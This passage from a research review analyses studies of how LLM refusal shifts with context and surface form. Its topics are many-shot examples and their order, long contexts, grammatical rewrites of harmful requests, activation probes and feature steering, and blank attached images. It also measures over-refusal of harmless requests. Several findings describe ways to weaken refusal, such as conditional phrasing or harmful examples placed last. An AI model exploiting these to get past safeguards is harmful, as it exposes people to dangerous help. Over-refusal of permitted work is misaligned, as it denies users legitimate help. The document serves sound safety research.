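The left side is the logarithm of the odds of compliance. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, β<sub>2</sub> is zero. A positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution. Going from 0 to 32 harmless examples raises N<sub>b</sub> + 1 from 1 to 33, which multiplies the odds by 33<sup>β<sub>2</sub></sup>.

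| Model | Compliance without examples | β<sub>2</sub> | Odds multiplier for 32 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.2010 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.1782 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.0118 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.0319 | 1.12 |

The multipliers assume a natural logarithm, which is what "log" normally means in statistics, though Dai and Patel do not state the base. With base 10, Gemma's multiplier would be 0.74, but the signs would not change.

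Halving the odds is a substantial change that would lower a compliance rate of 60% to about 43%. The multiplier for GPT-OSS-20B would raise a rate of 10% to only 11%, so its "amplification" is a real but very small effect in a very large sample. For OLMo, the data are consistent with the harmful-count hypothesis.

On the evidence account, harmless examples should make no difference, yet adding them diluted the effect of the harmful ones in Gemma and Llama. The harmless examples came first, so adding more of them left the harmful ones next to the final request, which rules out position as the reason. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the drop better than the idea that harmless examples only take some influence away from the harmful ones. That would at most bring compliance back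 to its level without examples, and Llama's compliance fell 10.5 points below that level with 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples.

Adding examples also makes the conversation longer, so β<sub>2</sub> combines the effect of their content with the effect of length. If length by itself weakened refusal, it would push β<sub>2</sub> upward. In Gemma and Llama, β<sub>2</sub> is clearly negative, so any such length effect was smaller than the opposing effect of content at the lengths tested. Those lengths were moderate by current standards, at most roughly 64,000 tokens for 128 examples of 2,000 characters.

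### The order of the examples and the phrases in them

All three hypotheses reduce a conversation to one or two counts, so they predict that the order of the examples makes no difference. Dai and Patel tested five orders of 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last. Putting them last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, while GPT-OSS-20B changed by no more than 2 points. Putting them in the middle had nearly the same effect as putting them first, so their closeness to the final request seems to matter more than their exact position.

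The order effect is further evidence that refusal does not depend only on the shape of the context, since the number of turns and their layout stayed the same. But it does not show good judgment about harm. If refusal depended on the conversation as a whole, there would be no obvious reason for the same 64 turns to produce such different results in a different order. Liu's label experiments showed a similar sensitivity to the last example.

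Dai and Patel also compared learning to comply with learning to copy. They began every example answer with a fixed string, either the word "Answer:" or a phrase of cheerful agreement, and counted how often the model's own response began the same way. Llama copied "Answer:" in 86.9% of its refusals and the agreeing phrase in 51.5%, so it often adopted the form of the earlier answers and still declined to help. When a quarter of the examples were harmful, it copied "Answer:" in at least 86% of all its responses but complied less often than it did without examples.

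Gemma showed the opposite pattern, copying the agreeing phrase in 52.1% of the responses in which it complied but only 0.1% of those in which it refused. Its refusals apparently replace the whole response, including any format it would otherwise have copied. The agreeing phrase also lowered Gemma's compliance by about 20 points but raised compliance in Llama and OLMo. Part of that increase could come from the judge, WildGuard, if it sometimes counts an agreeable opening as compliance.

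These results limit how far the random-label finding of Min and colleagues extends to refusal. Llama copied the format of its examples very readily, as that finding would suggest. But format copying and compliance did not change together, so a model's imitation of a conversation's layout is not evidence that its refusals depend on that layout.

### How the effect changes during training

OLMo's developers publish versions from several stages of post-training, so Dai and Patel could look for the stage at which harmless examples stop affecting harmful compliance. After supervised fine-tuning, β<sub>2</sub> was +0.0919, so 32 harmless examples multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.38. After direct preference optimization (DPO), β<sub>2</sub> was −0.0114 and no longer significant. It stayed near zero and not significant after a final stage of reinforcement learning, although that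 stage lowered compliance overall.

In a model that has only learned to reproduce good answers, cooperation may therefore be one general tendency that any helpful turn strengthens. Preference optimization could separate refusal from that tendency by contrasting preferred and rejected responses to the same request. But the training stages also differ in their data, so the comparison can't show whether the DPO method or its data made the difference. It also covers only one model family, so it can't show whether the change would appear in models from other developers.

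### One earlier exchange

A single harmless exchange can change a model's response. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave nine commercial models 60 requests for a critical opinion, each asking the model to name one institution of a given kind that deserves a given criticism. All nine models complied less often when they had first answered a factual question on the same topic. Compliance fell by an average of 17.8 points, and the drop was significant in seven models.

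In another of Jordan's conditions, the user began with an extreme version of the request, got a refusal, and then asked for the milder version. Claude Opus 5 complied with 29.3% of the mild requests when they came first, 10.8% after answering the factual question and 65.8% after refusing the extreme version. The last two results differ by 55 points, even though both conversations had one earlier exchange. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with 24.7% of the mild requests when they came first and less than 2% after either kind of exchange. So the content of the earlier exchange made a large difference for Claude and hardly any for Gemini.

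These requests were borderline matters of opinion, and a model may decline to criticize an institution for reasons other than harm. A factual question may set a factual tone in which an opinion seems out of place. The drop is in the same direction as the dilution in Gemma and Llama, but the causes may be different.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a steering method with a gate that opens when the model's activations show a strong enough refusal signal. The gate opened for 93.0% of clearly harmful requests on their own and for 89.5% when a harmless exchange on a related topic came first. This is a small piece of evidence that one earlier harmless exchange has little effect on the refusal signal, but the check did not measure how often the model refused.

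### Refusal in very long contexts

Jordan's conversations were short, and the longest in Dai and Patel's study used only part of the context length that current models accept. Experiments on length usually insert filler and measure how refusal changes. Kim and colleagues found that context length predicted the loss of refusal better than the content of the filler. However, their main runs also included an instruction that pushed the model not to refuse, so they do not isolate the effect of length. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly refused.

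Length had much less effect when there was no such pressure. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) included a control condition in which 15 models received an openly harmful request inside harmless text. The average safety score was 100% without filler, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Most models stayed above 90%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%. Responses counted as safe unless they fully delivered the harmful help, so the scores may hide some loss of refusal. Even so, the results show that tens of thousands of extra tokens are not enough to switch off refusal in most models.

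Conversations with a hostile user show much larger declines. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful goal after the model refused. The share of safe responses fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% at a depth of 11, and continued to fall in longer conversations. But the user's pressure and the model's earlier concessions also accumulate as such a conversation gets longer. According to the paper, its results do not show that accumulated context is the sole cause of the decline.

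Refusal can also rise with length. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks and to harmless versions of them. With random tokens after the task description, the four models behaved very differently:

| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
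|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens; not tested beyond that |

The size of the drop in Grok's refusal rate is uncertain, because the paper's abstract gives a final rate of about 10% and its main text describes a fall by half. Grok refused less but did not give more harmful help, because it could no longer do the harmful tasks. Judged by refusal rate alone, this agent would wrongly appear more dangerous after the padding.

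GPT-4.1-nano, by contrast, refused more often as its ability declined, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals. A different kind of experiment supports that suspicion. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models about an invented world described in a long document. Some questions contained a false statement about that world, which the model should have corrected. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of declining to answer rose from 0% with 2,000 tokens of text to 90% with 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 15% to 79% with 512,000. The rate rose less in the other three models.

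These questions were all harmless. A model may decline because it can't find the relevant passage or because it won't assist a crime, and a judge that looks only for refusals may give both responses the same label. A study of length therefore needs harmless requests at every length, to check that refusal still separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error in agents, failing to refuse prohibited actions and refusing allowed ones, over interactions that average 14.7 turns. It does not compare short interactions with long ones, but it shows large differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol had a correct-refusal rate of 78% and an over-refusal rate of 7%. Mistral Large 3 had rates of 12% and 33%, so it refused allowed actions at a higher rate than prohibited ones. Its refusals did not follow the rules, which is a different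 problem from simply being too cautious or too permissive.

### Whether length weakens all instructions

If models follow every kind of instruction less well as a conversation gets longer, we could learn little about safety training in particular from a loss of refusal. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested whether models keep following harmless rules, such as a required style or a word limit, by simulating 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each with 11 models. When the user gave a single rule in the first turn, the share of responses that followed it fell by an average of 26% by the last turn. For the best model, it fell by up to 12%. With three rules from the start, the average drop was 38%.

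Replacing the old rule with a new one brought accuracy back to the level of the first turn, even late in the conversation. So accuracy seems to depend more on how far back the instruction is than on the total length of the conversation. This resembles the order effect in Dai and Patel's study, where the harmful examples had the most influence when they came right before the final request.

The same weakness affects safety rules when they are part of the conversation. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes agents that break a safety rule stated many turns earlier, although nobody is trying to mislead them. The rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer,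 which suggests that part of the problem was memory rather than a loss of the ability to recognize harm.

Longer interactions also produce more failures for a purely arithmetical reason. Let h<sub>t</sub> be the probability that an agent first breaks a rule at step t, given that it has followed the rule until then. The probability that it gets through T steps without a violation is:

(1 − h<sub>1</sub>)(1 − h<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − h<sub>T</sub>)

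If an agent has a constant 0.5% risk of a violation at each step, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is about 39%, even though the agent is no less reliable at the last step than at the first. Shen and colleagues prove a general version: if the risk at each step stays above a sequence of numbers whose sum is infinite, a violation is almost certain eventually. The number of failures per conversation will therefore rise with length even if refusal does not weaken. To show that refusal weakens, researchers have to compare the failure rate per request at different points in the conversation.

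Trained refusal may behave differently from a rule in the prompt during a long conversation. By turn 50, a rule given in turn 1 is far back in the context, whereas trained refusal is stored in the weights and the harmful request is usually the latest message. This could explain why most models in Fu and colleagues' control condition continued to refuse while the models in the SEQUOR study stopped following a simple rule. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

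### Why two studies disagree about harmless examples

Dai and Patel found that harmless examples strengthened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. Kim and colleagues, whose experiments included the same model, found that harmless examples weakened refusal about as much as harmful ones did. A difference between models therefore can't fully explain the conflicting results.

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the added instruction. An earlier turn in which the assistant helps with an ordinary request may reinforce whatever role the conversation has given it. Without special instructions, that role is a normal assistant, which refuses harmful requests. If the prompt asks the assistant not to refuse, the same turn can become an example of following that instruction. Harmless examples could then have opposite effects in the two studies even if the model reads them the same way.

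The results also depend on the choice of test requests. Kim and colleagues selected 50 requests that the models had refused under a neutral instruction. Compliance with those requests started at zero, so it could rise but not fall, and the experiment could not have detected dilution. Dai and Patel did not filter their requests this way, and Llama complied with a third of them before seeing any examples. Selection explains why Kim and colleagues could not have found that harmless examples lowered compliance, but not why those examples raised it as much as harmful ones did.

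Kim and colleagues also used contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, about twice Dai and Patel's maximum, and compared contexts that were each filled with one kind of material. Dai and Patel mostly added harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones. Length might dominate only in contexts longer than those Dai and Patel tested. The outcome measures also differ, since Kim and colleagues had a judge look for harmful answers and Dai and Patel counted everything except refusals.

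Post-training may also help explain the conflicting results. Kim and colleagues found that before instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones. Tuning made it more resistant to the harmful examples but less resistant to the harmless ones. Training against the many-shot effect might have taught the model to respond to many examples combined with harmful content, without covering long harmless contexts. But Dai and Patel also tested a tuned version and found it still more vulnerable to harmful examples, so training alone can't explain the conflict.

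An experiment that decides between these explanations would vary the instruction, the examples and the length independently, with the same model, requests and judge. Let L be the length of the context in tokens, and let I be 1 if the prompt contains the instruction against refusal and 0 if it does not. The regression then becomes:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> log(N<sub>h</sub> + 1) + β<sub>2</sub> log(N<sub>b</sub> + 1) + β<sub>3</sub> log L + I × (γ<sub>0</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub> log(N<sub>b</sub> + 1) + γ<sub>3</sub> log L)

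The researchers would have to use both short and long examples to separate β<sub>2</sub> from β<sub>3</sub>, so that the number of examples and the total length do not rise together. If the instruction explains the conflict, β<sub>2</sub> will be negative and β<sub>2</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub> positive. If length explains it, β<sub>3</sub> will be clearly positive even without the instruction, and contexts of equal length will have similar effects whatever they contain. Testing harmless final requests at every length would show whether the model is losing its ability to recognize harm or its ability to handle any request after so much text.

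The effect of selecting requests is easier to check because Dai and Patel's existing responses may be enough. They could split the 1,404 requests by whether Llama refused them in both runs without examples and estimate β<sub>2</sub> separately for each group. If selection accounts for part of the conflict, the dilution should come mainly from requests that Llama sometimes answers.

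## Experiments that change the form of a request and keep its meaning

Experiments on surface form reword the request and leave out the earlier turns. Klerings and colleagues have done this most thoroughly for grammar. They measured how models answer harmful requests in different grammatical forms, looked for the cause in the models' activations and training data, and then changed the data to see whether the effect of form went away.

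### Harmful requests in eight grammatical forms

The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related topics, all phrased as commands. A language model rewrote each one in seven other forms: a statement, a conditional, a noun phrase, and questions in the present, past, future and passive. For example, "Explain how to bake bread" could become "How is bread baked?" or "An explanation of the baking of bread".

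Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that models often answer harmful requests rewritten in the past tense. Their rewrites also turned commands into questions, so it was unclear which change mattered. Klerings and colleagues later tested present-tense and past-tense questions separately and found that both changes made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The study covered 16 open models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Harmful compliance was the share of requests for which at least one of ten responses was both compliant and harmful. In every model, it was higher for the worst form of request than for commands, by 15 points in Tulu-3 70B and 71 points in Apertus 8B. Larger models weren't reliably better, and in three of the eight families the gap was wider in the larger model.

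Picking the worst of seven forms after seeing the results can exaggerate a gap, since one form will come out worst even if the forms differ only by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation here because the conditional was the worst form in all 16 models.

The rewrites may not all have kept the original meaning. The researchers instructed the rewriting model to preserve it, and they checked samples by hand for correct grammar. But a question about the past may be a historical question, and a conditional may sound like speculation, so some rewrites could reasonably seem less harmful than the originals. That would not fully justify the models' answers, because an answer counted only if the judge model, WildGuard, labeled it harmful, and a model that treated a request as a history question could have given a harmless answer.

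### Whether refusal needs both harm and a command

Klerings and colleagues tested Gemma-2 2B, a small model outside the main 16, on harmful and harmless requests in every form. The detailed results can therefore be used to check their "soft" conjunction of harm and command. The model always chose the most likely token.

| Form | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
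| Command | 100% | 25% | 75 points |
| Statement | 98% | 30% | 68 points |
| Passive question | 90% | 8% | 82 points |
| Present question | 89% | 16% | 73 points |
| Future question | 88% | 16% | 72 points |
| Past question | 83% | 17% | 66 points |
| Noun phrase | 79% | 13% | 66 points |
| Conditional | 76% | 8% | 68 points |

Harm raised the refusal rate by at least 66 points in every form. If the model refused only commands, harm would make almost no difference in the other forms. The measure of joint dependence for commands and conditionals is (100 − 25) − (76 − 8) = 7 points, compared with 90 in the invented example of a model that refuses only harmful commands. The true joint dependence could be somewhat larger, since the model already refused 100% of harmful commands. Still, it refused at least three quarters of the harmful requests in every form, so the paper's suggestion that syntax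 is "necessary but not sufficient" for refusal is too strong for this model.

A threshold describes these results better. Let h be how harmful a request seems to the model and s how much its form resembles the requests that the model learned to refuse. The model refuses if

a·h + b·s > t

where a and b are weights and t is the threshold. If a is much larger than b, the model refuses a blatantly harmful request in almost any form and answers an everyday request in any form. Form then makes a difference mainly to requests near the threshold.

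In a control experiment with 60 everyday commands, three of the larger models refused at most 1% of the time. The same models refused 10% to 35% of the harmless JailbreakBench commands, which resemble harmful ones, and 90% to 99% of the harmful commands. So phrasing a request as a command isn't enough to cause a refusal when nothing in it suggests harm.

Gemma-2 2B may not be typical, however. Refusal in a model such as Apertus 8B, with its 71-point gap, could depend much more on form. Checking this would require also measuring how often that model refuses harmless requests in each form.

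### How much of the gap comes from counting the worst of ten

The 71-point gap is a difference in the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer in ten tries, so it doesn't mean that grammar changed 71% of the model's responses. If 85 of 100 requests received at least one harmful answer, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 8.5%, if only one try for each of those requests produced a harmful answer, to 85%, if all ten did.

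Repeating a request can produce harmful answers without any rewording. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests unchanged to Llama 2-7B. A strict judge model found no harmful answers with one try per request, but with 100 tries it found at least one for half of the requests.

Klerings and colleagues gave every form ten tries, so repetition can't explain why conditionals did worse than commands in all 16 models, though it does affect the size of the gap. Since most people ask only once in ordinary use, the results are better evidence of which forms weaken refusal than of how much they weaken it there.

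### A probe for harm

A model might answer a harmful rewrite because the new form obscures the harm, or because the model represents the harm but doesn't act on it. To distinguish these explanations, Klerings and colleagues trained a probe on the models' activations. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a request and calculated one average for harmful requests, μ<sub>harmful</sub>, and another for harmless ones, μ<sub>harmless</sub>. A new request with activations x then got the score:

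cos(x, μ<sub>harmful</sub>) − cos(x, μ<sub>harmless</sub>)

The cosine measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction. The probe classified the request as harmful if the average score across layers was zero or higher.

The researchers trained the probe only on commands, using 70% of them, and tested it on the other 30% in all eight forms. Its accuracy was around 70% in each form. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the requests are harmful. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models' representation of harm stays intact when the grammar changes.

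A probe with 70% accuracy can't establish that conclusion, because the models' own refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. If a refusal counts as a guess that a command is harmful, the guesses are right about 82% of the time for Qwen-2.5 7B, 87% for Apertus 8B and 90% for Gemma-2 9B. These models evidently use information about harm that the probe doesn't detect, and changing a request's form could weaken that information without affecting the probe's accuracy.

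The test sets are also small. Each has about 60 requests, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 6 points, although the researchers repeated the split several times. The result still shows that some information about harm carries over from commands to other forms, which is consistent with other evidence that models have separate internal signals for harm and refusal.

### Strengthening an "imperative" feature

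The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for a causal link between grammar and refusal. This tool breaks a model's activations down into directions called features, drawn from a large dictionary. Only a few features are active for any given text, and a language model labels each feature with a short description.

They started with harmful conditionals that Gemma-2 2B had answered. Using gradients, they estimated which features in the first five layers would most increase the activations along the refusal direction at layer 15. They kept the features whose activity differed between commands and conditionals in unrelated texts, then chose by hand those with labels about grammar or phrasing. The most effective feature is labelled as describing imperative verbs and commands.

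Without steering, Gemma-2 2B answered 97 of the 700 harmful rewrites. Strengthening the imperative feature made it refuse all 97. It also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless rewrites it had previously answered, depending on the form. Strengthening three random features to the same level made it refuse 18% of the harmful rewrites on average, so some of the effect comes from merely disturbing the activations. In Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, strengthening features related to instructions turned 97% and 98% of harmful answers into refusals.

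Weakening the imperative feature had much less effect. Of the 100 harmful commands it had refused, Gemma-2 2B then complied harmfully with 8% and answered 23% without giving harmful information. If refusal depended on a command signal and this feature carried all of it, weakening the feature should have stopped most refusals. Other features may carry part of the signal, or the harm may be enough to cause refusal without it. Klerings and colleagues favor the second explanation, which fits a threshold on the combined evidence of harm and command better than a rule that requires both.

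The random features are a weak control. The researchers selected the imperative feature because it increases the refusal signal, and they made it strong enough to push that signal above its usual level in refused requests. A feature chosen this way would probably cause many refusals whatever it represents. A better control would be a feature that raises the refusal signal equally but responds the same way to commands and conditionals.

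The feature may also represent something broader than grammar. Two features with labels about "how to" phrases turned 91% and 96% of the harmful answers into refusals, although such phrases are common in questions. Requests for instructions are more likely to be dangerous than requests for opinions, so a feature that detects requests for instructions would carry some information about harm. The labels are too rough to show whether the two features detect grammar or requests for instructions.

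### Changing the grammar of the training examples

Most prompts in the post-training data that Klerings and colleagues examined are commands, and 96% to 97% are in the active voice. But the safety examples in the Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 data are split more evenly between commands and questions than the data as a whole. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the models were trained on few refusals of anything but commands.

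The researchers suggest that the many commands in the rest of the data outweigh the more balanced safety examples. Another possibility is that the safety examples include many plain questions but few conditionals or noun phrases. The researchers' count would not show this, because it distinguished only commands from questions.

They tested the effect of the training data by fine-tuning three versions of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on a tenth of the Tulu-3 data. The first version's data had no safety examples. Safety examples made up 1% of the data for the other two, all written as commands for one version and in a mixture of forms for the other. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version answered at least once in ten tries.

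| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

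Mixing the forms lowered harmful compliance with conditionals from 85% to 8%. The paper calls this the change in the worst case, but harmful compliance with commands rose from 0% to 23%, making commands the new worst case. The highest rate across all eight forms therefore fell from 85% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues attribute the rise for commands to fewer safety examples phrased as commands, combined with the many ordinary examples that train the model to obey them.

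Refusals learned from commands transferred unevenly to other forms. Compared with using no safety examples, training on refused commands lowered harmful compliance by 31 points for present questions but only 5 for conditionals. A harmful command therefore appears to be closer to a present question than to a conditional, as measured by the similarity K in Lu and colleagues' account. The ten-try measure may exaggerate the contrast, because a model can refuse much more often and still comply once in ten tries.

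The version trained without safety examples answered 90% of the harmful conditionals but only 38% of the commands, so the difference between forms existed before any dedicated safety training. Some of it may come from pretraining or from the ordinary instructions. The experiment shows that more varied safety examples can greatly reduce the dependence on form, but not that uniform safety examples are its only source.

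General abilities hardly changed. Scores on three of four standard benchmarks were slightly higher after training on mixed forms than after training on commands, and the fourth was less than a point lower. But those benchmarks don't measure over-refusal, and the retrained models could also be refusing more harmless questions and conditionals. Testing them on the harmless JailbreakBench requests would show whether they are.

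In the released Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 models, the gap between forms was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Later stages of post-training widened it for some forms and narrowed it for others. Deep alignment, a defense that trains a model to resume refusing after it has started a harmful answer, only reduced the largest gap in Gemma-2 9B from 25 to 19 points. Klerings and colleagues take this as a sign that sensitivity to grammar is a separate problem from refusals that depend on the first few words of the response.

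### Sentence templates tied to subject areas

Models can also learn to associate a sentence pattern with a subject. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, deliberately created such an association. They gave each kind of fact its own syntactic template, a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb and noun. For example, sentences about which country a place is in had one template, and sentences about a work's genre had another. The wording gave no hint of the subject.

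The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples based on facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organizations and creative works. They then asked the models to complete facts using either the template from training or one from a different subject area. The table shows accuracy for the instruction-tuned versions.

| Wording of the template | Usual template for the subject | Template from another subject |
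|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92–94% | 40–51% |
| Synonyms | 91–93% | 40–43% |
| Antonyms | 90–93% | 41–56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13–24% | 24–27% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 53–84% | 44–63% |

Using another subject's template lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 points when the wording was otherwise the same as in training. Larger models had the same problem. Replacing key words with their antonyms had almost no effect within the usual template, so the models often gave the learned answer even when the sentence no longer expressed the learned relation.

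Grammar can only partly explain this. The sentences in the random-word test kept the same sequence of parts of speech, yet accuracy fell to 24% or less. High accuracy therefore required something close to the familiar wording as well as the familiar grammatical pattern.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same dependence in released models. On a sentiment task with synonyms in the templates, accuracy was 37 points lower across subject areas for OLMo-2-7B, 33 for GPT-4o and 56 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy did not drop on that test and dropped only 3 points on a test of logical inference, which the researchers attribute to memorization.

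The way the researchers sorted the templates weakens this part of the study. They didn't know which templates the models had seen with which subjects, so they counted a template as belonging to a subject if the model answered correctly with it, and as coming from another subject if the model answered incorrectly. A model that fails with one template will often fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, so some of the drop results from the sorting. The synthetic experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled which templates were associated with which subjects.

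In a case study on refusal, adding templates from unrelated training tasks to harmful requests sometimes lowered and sometimes raised OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's refusal rate.

### Attaching an image that has nothing to do with the request

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attaching a blank image to a request affects refusal when the text stays the same. Every request in a condition came with an identical image file, so the image carried no information about any particular request.

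The experiment used 100 neutral instructions, 100 borderline requests that only sound harmful, and 100 harmful requests. The table shows the rates for four commercial models with and without the blank image.

| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
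| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

The image made the first three models refuse borderline requests far more often, but two of them refused neutral instructions no more often than they did without it. The pattern again resembles a threshold, where form mainly affects requests whose content already raises some suspicion.

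The image also reduced harmful compliance, but it made refusal a poorer guide to whether a request was harmful. If every response without harmful content counts as a refusal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 82% of harmful requests without the image and 100% with it, but the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and borderline requests fell from 70 to 37 percentage points. The difference fell from 82 to 53 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 78 to 61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Refusal of harmful requests was already high, so refusal of harmless ones had much more room to increase.

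This behavior could be sensible, since people may attach images more often when they ask about sensitive matters, and a model could have learned that association. Zhang and colleagues could not measure how often this happens in real traffic, but they argued that a model using such an association should at least treat all uninformative images alike. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one. The refusal rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, was 16 points higher with a large blank image than with a small one.

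The researchers also tested whether the extra input length could explain the effect. They padded the text with irrelevant sentences until it used about as many tokens as an image. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of borderline requests without padding, 47% to 54% with it, and 73% to 86% with images of matching token length. This is further evidence that length alone often has little effect on refusal, at least up to about 2,300 extra tokens.

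Telling the models to ignore the image reduced the increase in refusal by only 6 to 12 points in the three affected commercial models. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose refusal rate had hardly changed with the blank image, the instruction raised refusal by about 32 points. Mentioning an attachment also raised this model's refusal rate in a further test where nothing was attached. The model refused 14% of borderline requests without a system message, 24% when the message asked it to respond to the text, and 40% when the message also mentioned disregarding an attached file. Replacing "file" with "image" made no difference.

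The effect doesn't occur in every model that accepts images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B did not refuse significantly more borderline requests. In Pixtral-12B, the blank image instead raised compliance with harmful requests from 48% to 81%. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 28 to 32 points more borderline requests with an image in three separate runs, but two earlier generations of the same family showed no significant change. The researchers ran these open models themselves without a moderation filter, so an outside filter can't explain the results.

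### Personas, paraphrases and smaller changes

Ordinary paraphrases often affect refusal less than the choice of model does. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured refusals of harmless classification tasks in 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They asked the models how a person with a given identity would classify a text, using 15 identities, three tasks and nine versions of the prompt. The choice of model influenced refusal most, followed by the task and the identity, while the version of the prompt influenced it least.

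Refusal rates differed greatly between models. When the task was to judge how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the prompts, Llama 3 8B refused 23%, and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Qwen2.5 32B refused no prompts on any task. Newer models sometimes refused more often than older ones. The rate was 0.2% for the first Gemma 7B and 13% for Gemma 2 9B. Personas affected refusal in some models but not in others. Across all tasks, the models refused 14.7% of prompts about a Black person and 4.2% of prompts about an able-bodied person.

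Wording may still matter in some models despite this ranking, because the average includes several models that never refuse and so can't be sensitive to wording. The nine versions also combined three wordings with three response formats. Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the offensiveness prompts that allowed a free answer, far above its average of 23%. But requiring a single label changes what the user is asking for, and the persona changes whose judgment the model has to predict, so neither is purely a matter of surface form.

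Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless requests and found that models accepted some wordings and refused close alternatives. The two Llama 2 models refused around 60% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused about 2%. The similarity threshold for a paraphrase was fairly loose, and some variants deliberately used milder or stronger keywords, so accepting one variant and refusing another isn't always an error.

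Replacing one word with a synonym can change whether a model refuses a request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) made such replacements in harmless requests and lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points across eight models. Replacing a word that had no influence on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points. The format of a question can also have an effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found different internal patterns for multiple-choice and open-ended questions in all three subject areas it tested.

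The effect of a paraphrase can also vary between models. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that a Llama model and Apertus both refused more often when a request came after a sentence attributing it to a lawyer or a supreme court. Paraphrasing that sentence changed the number of refusals by only one in 200 for the Llama model, but in Apertus it raised refusals from 34 to 57 for the lawyer and from 29 to 55 for the court.

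Changing what the user asks for can affect refusal far more than rewording the same request. Jordan took requests for usable material that current commercial models had refused and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests on all four tries. Jordan would have expected about 29 if rewriting had made no difference. Because the topic stayed the same, it can't have caused most of the original refusals. The models were responding to the kind of help the user wanted, which is part of a request's meaning, although the rewriting also changed some of the words.

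## Harmless requests that models refuse

To test whether a model ignores meaning, researchers need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these, including a question about how to kill a Python process. More recent studies use requests that are less obviously harmless, some of them from people at work.

### Questions with alarming words

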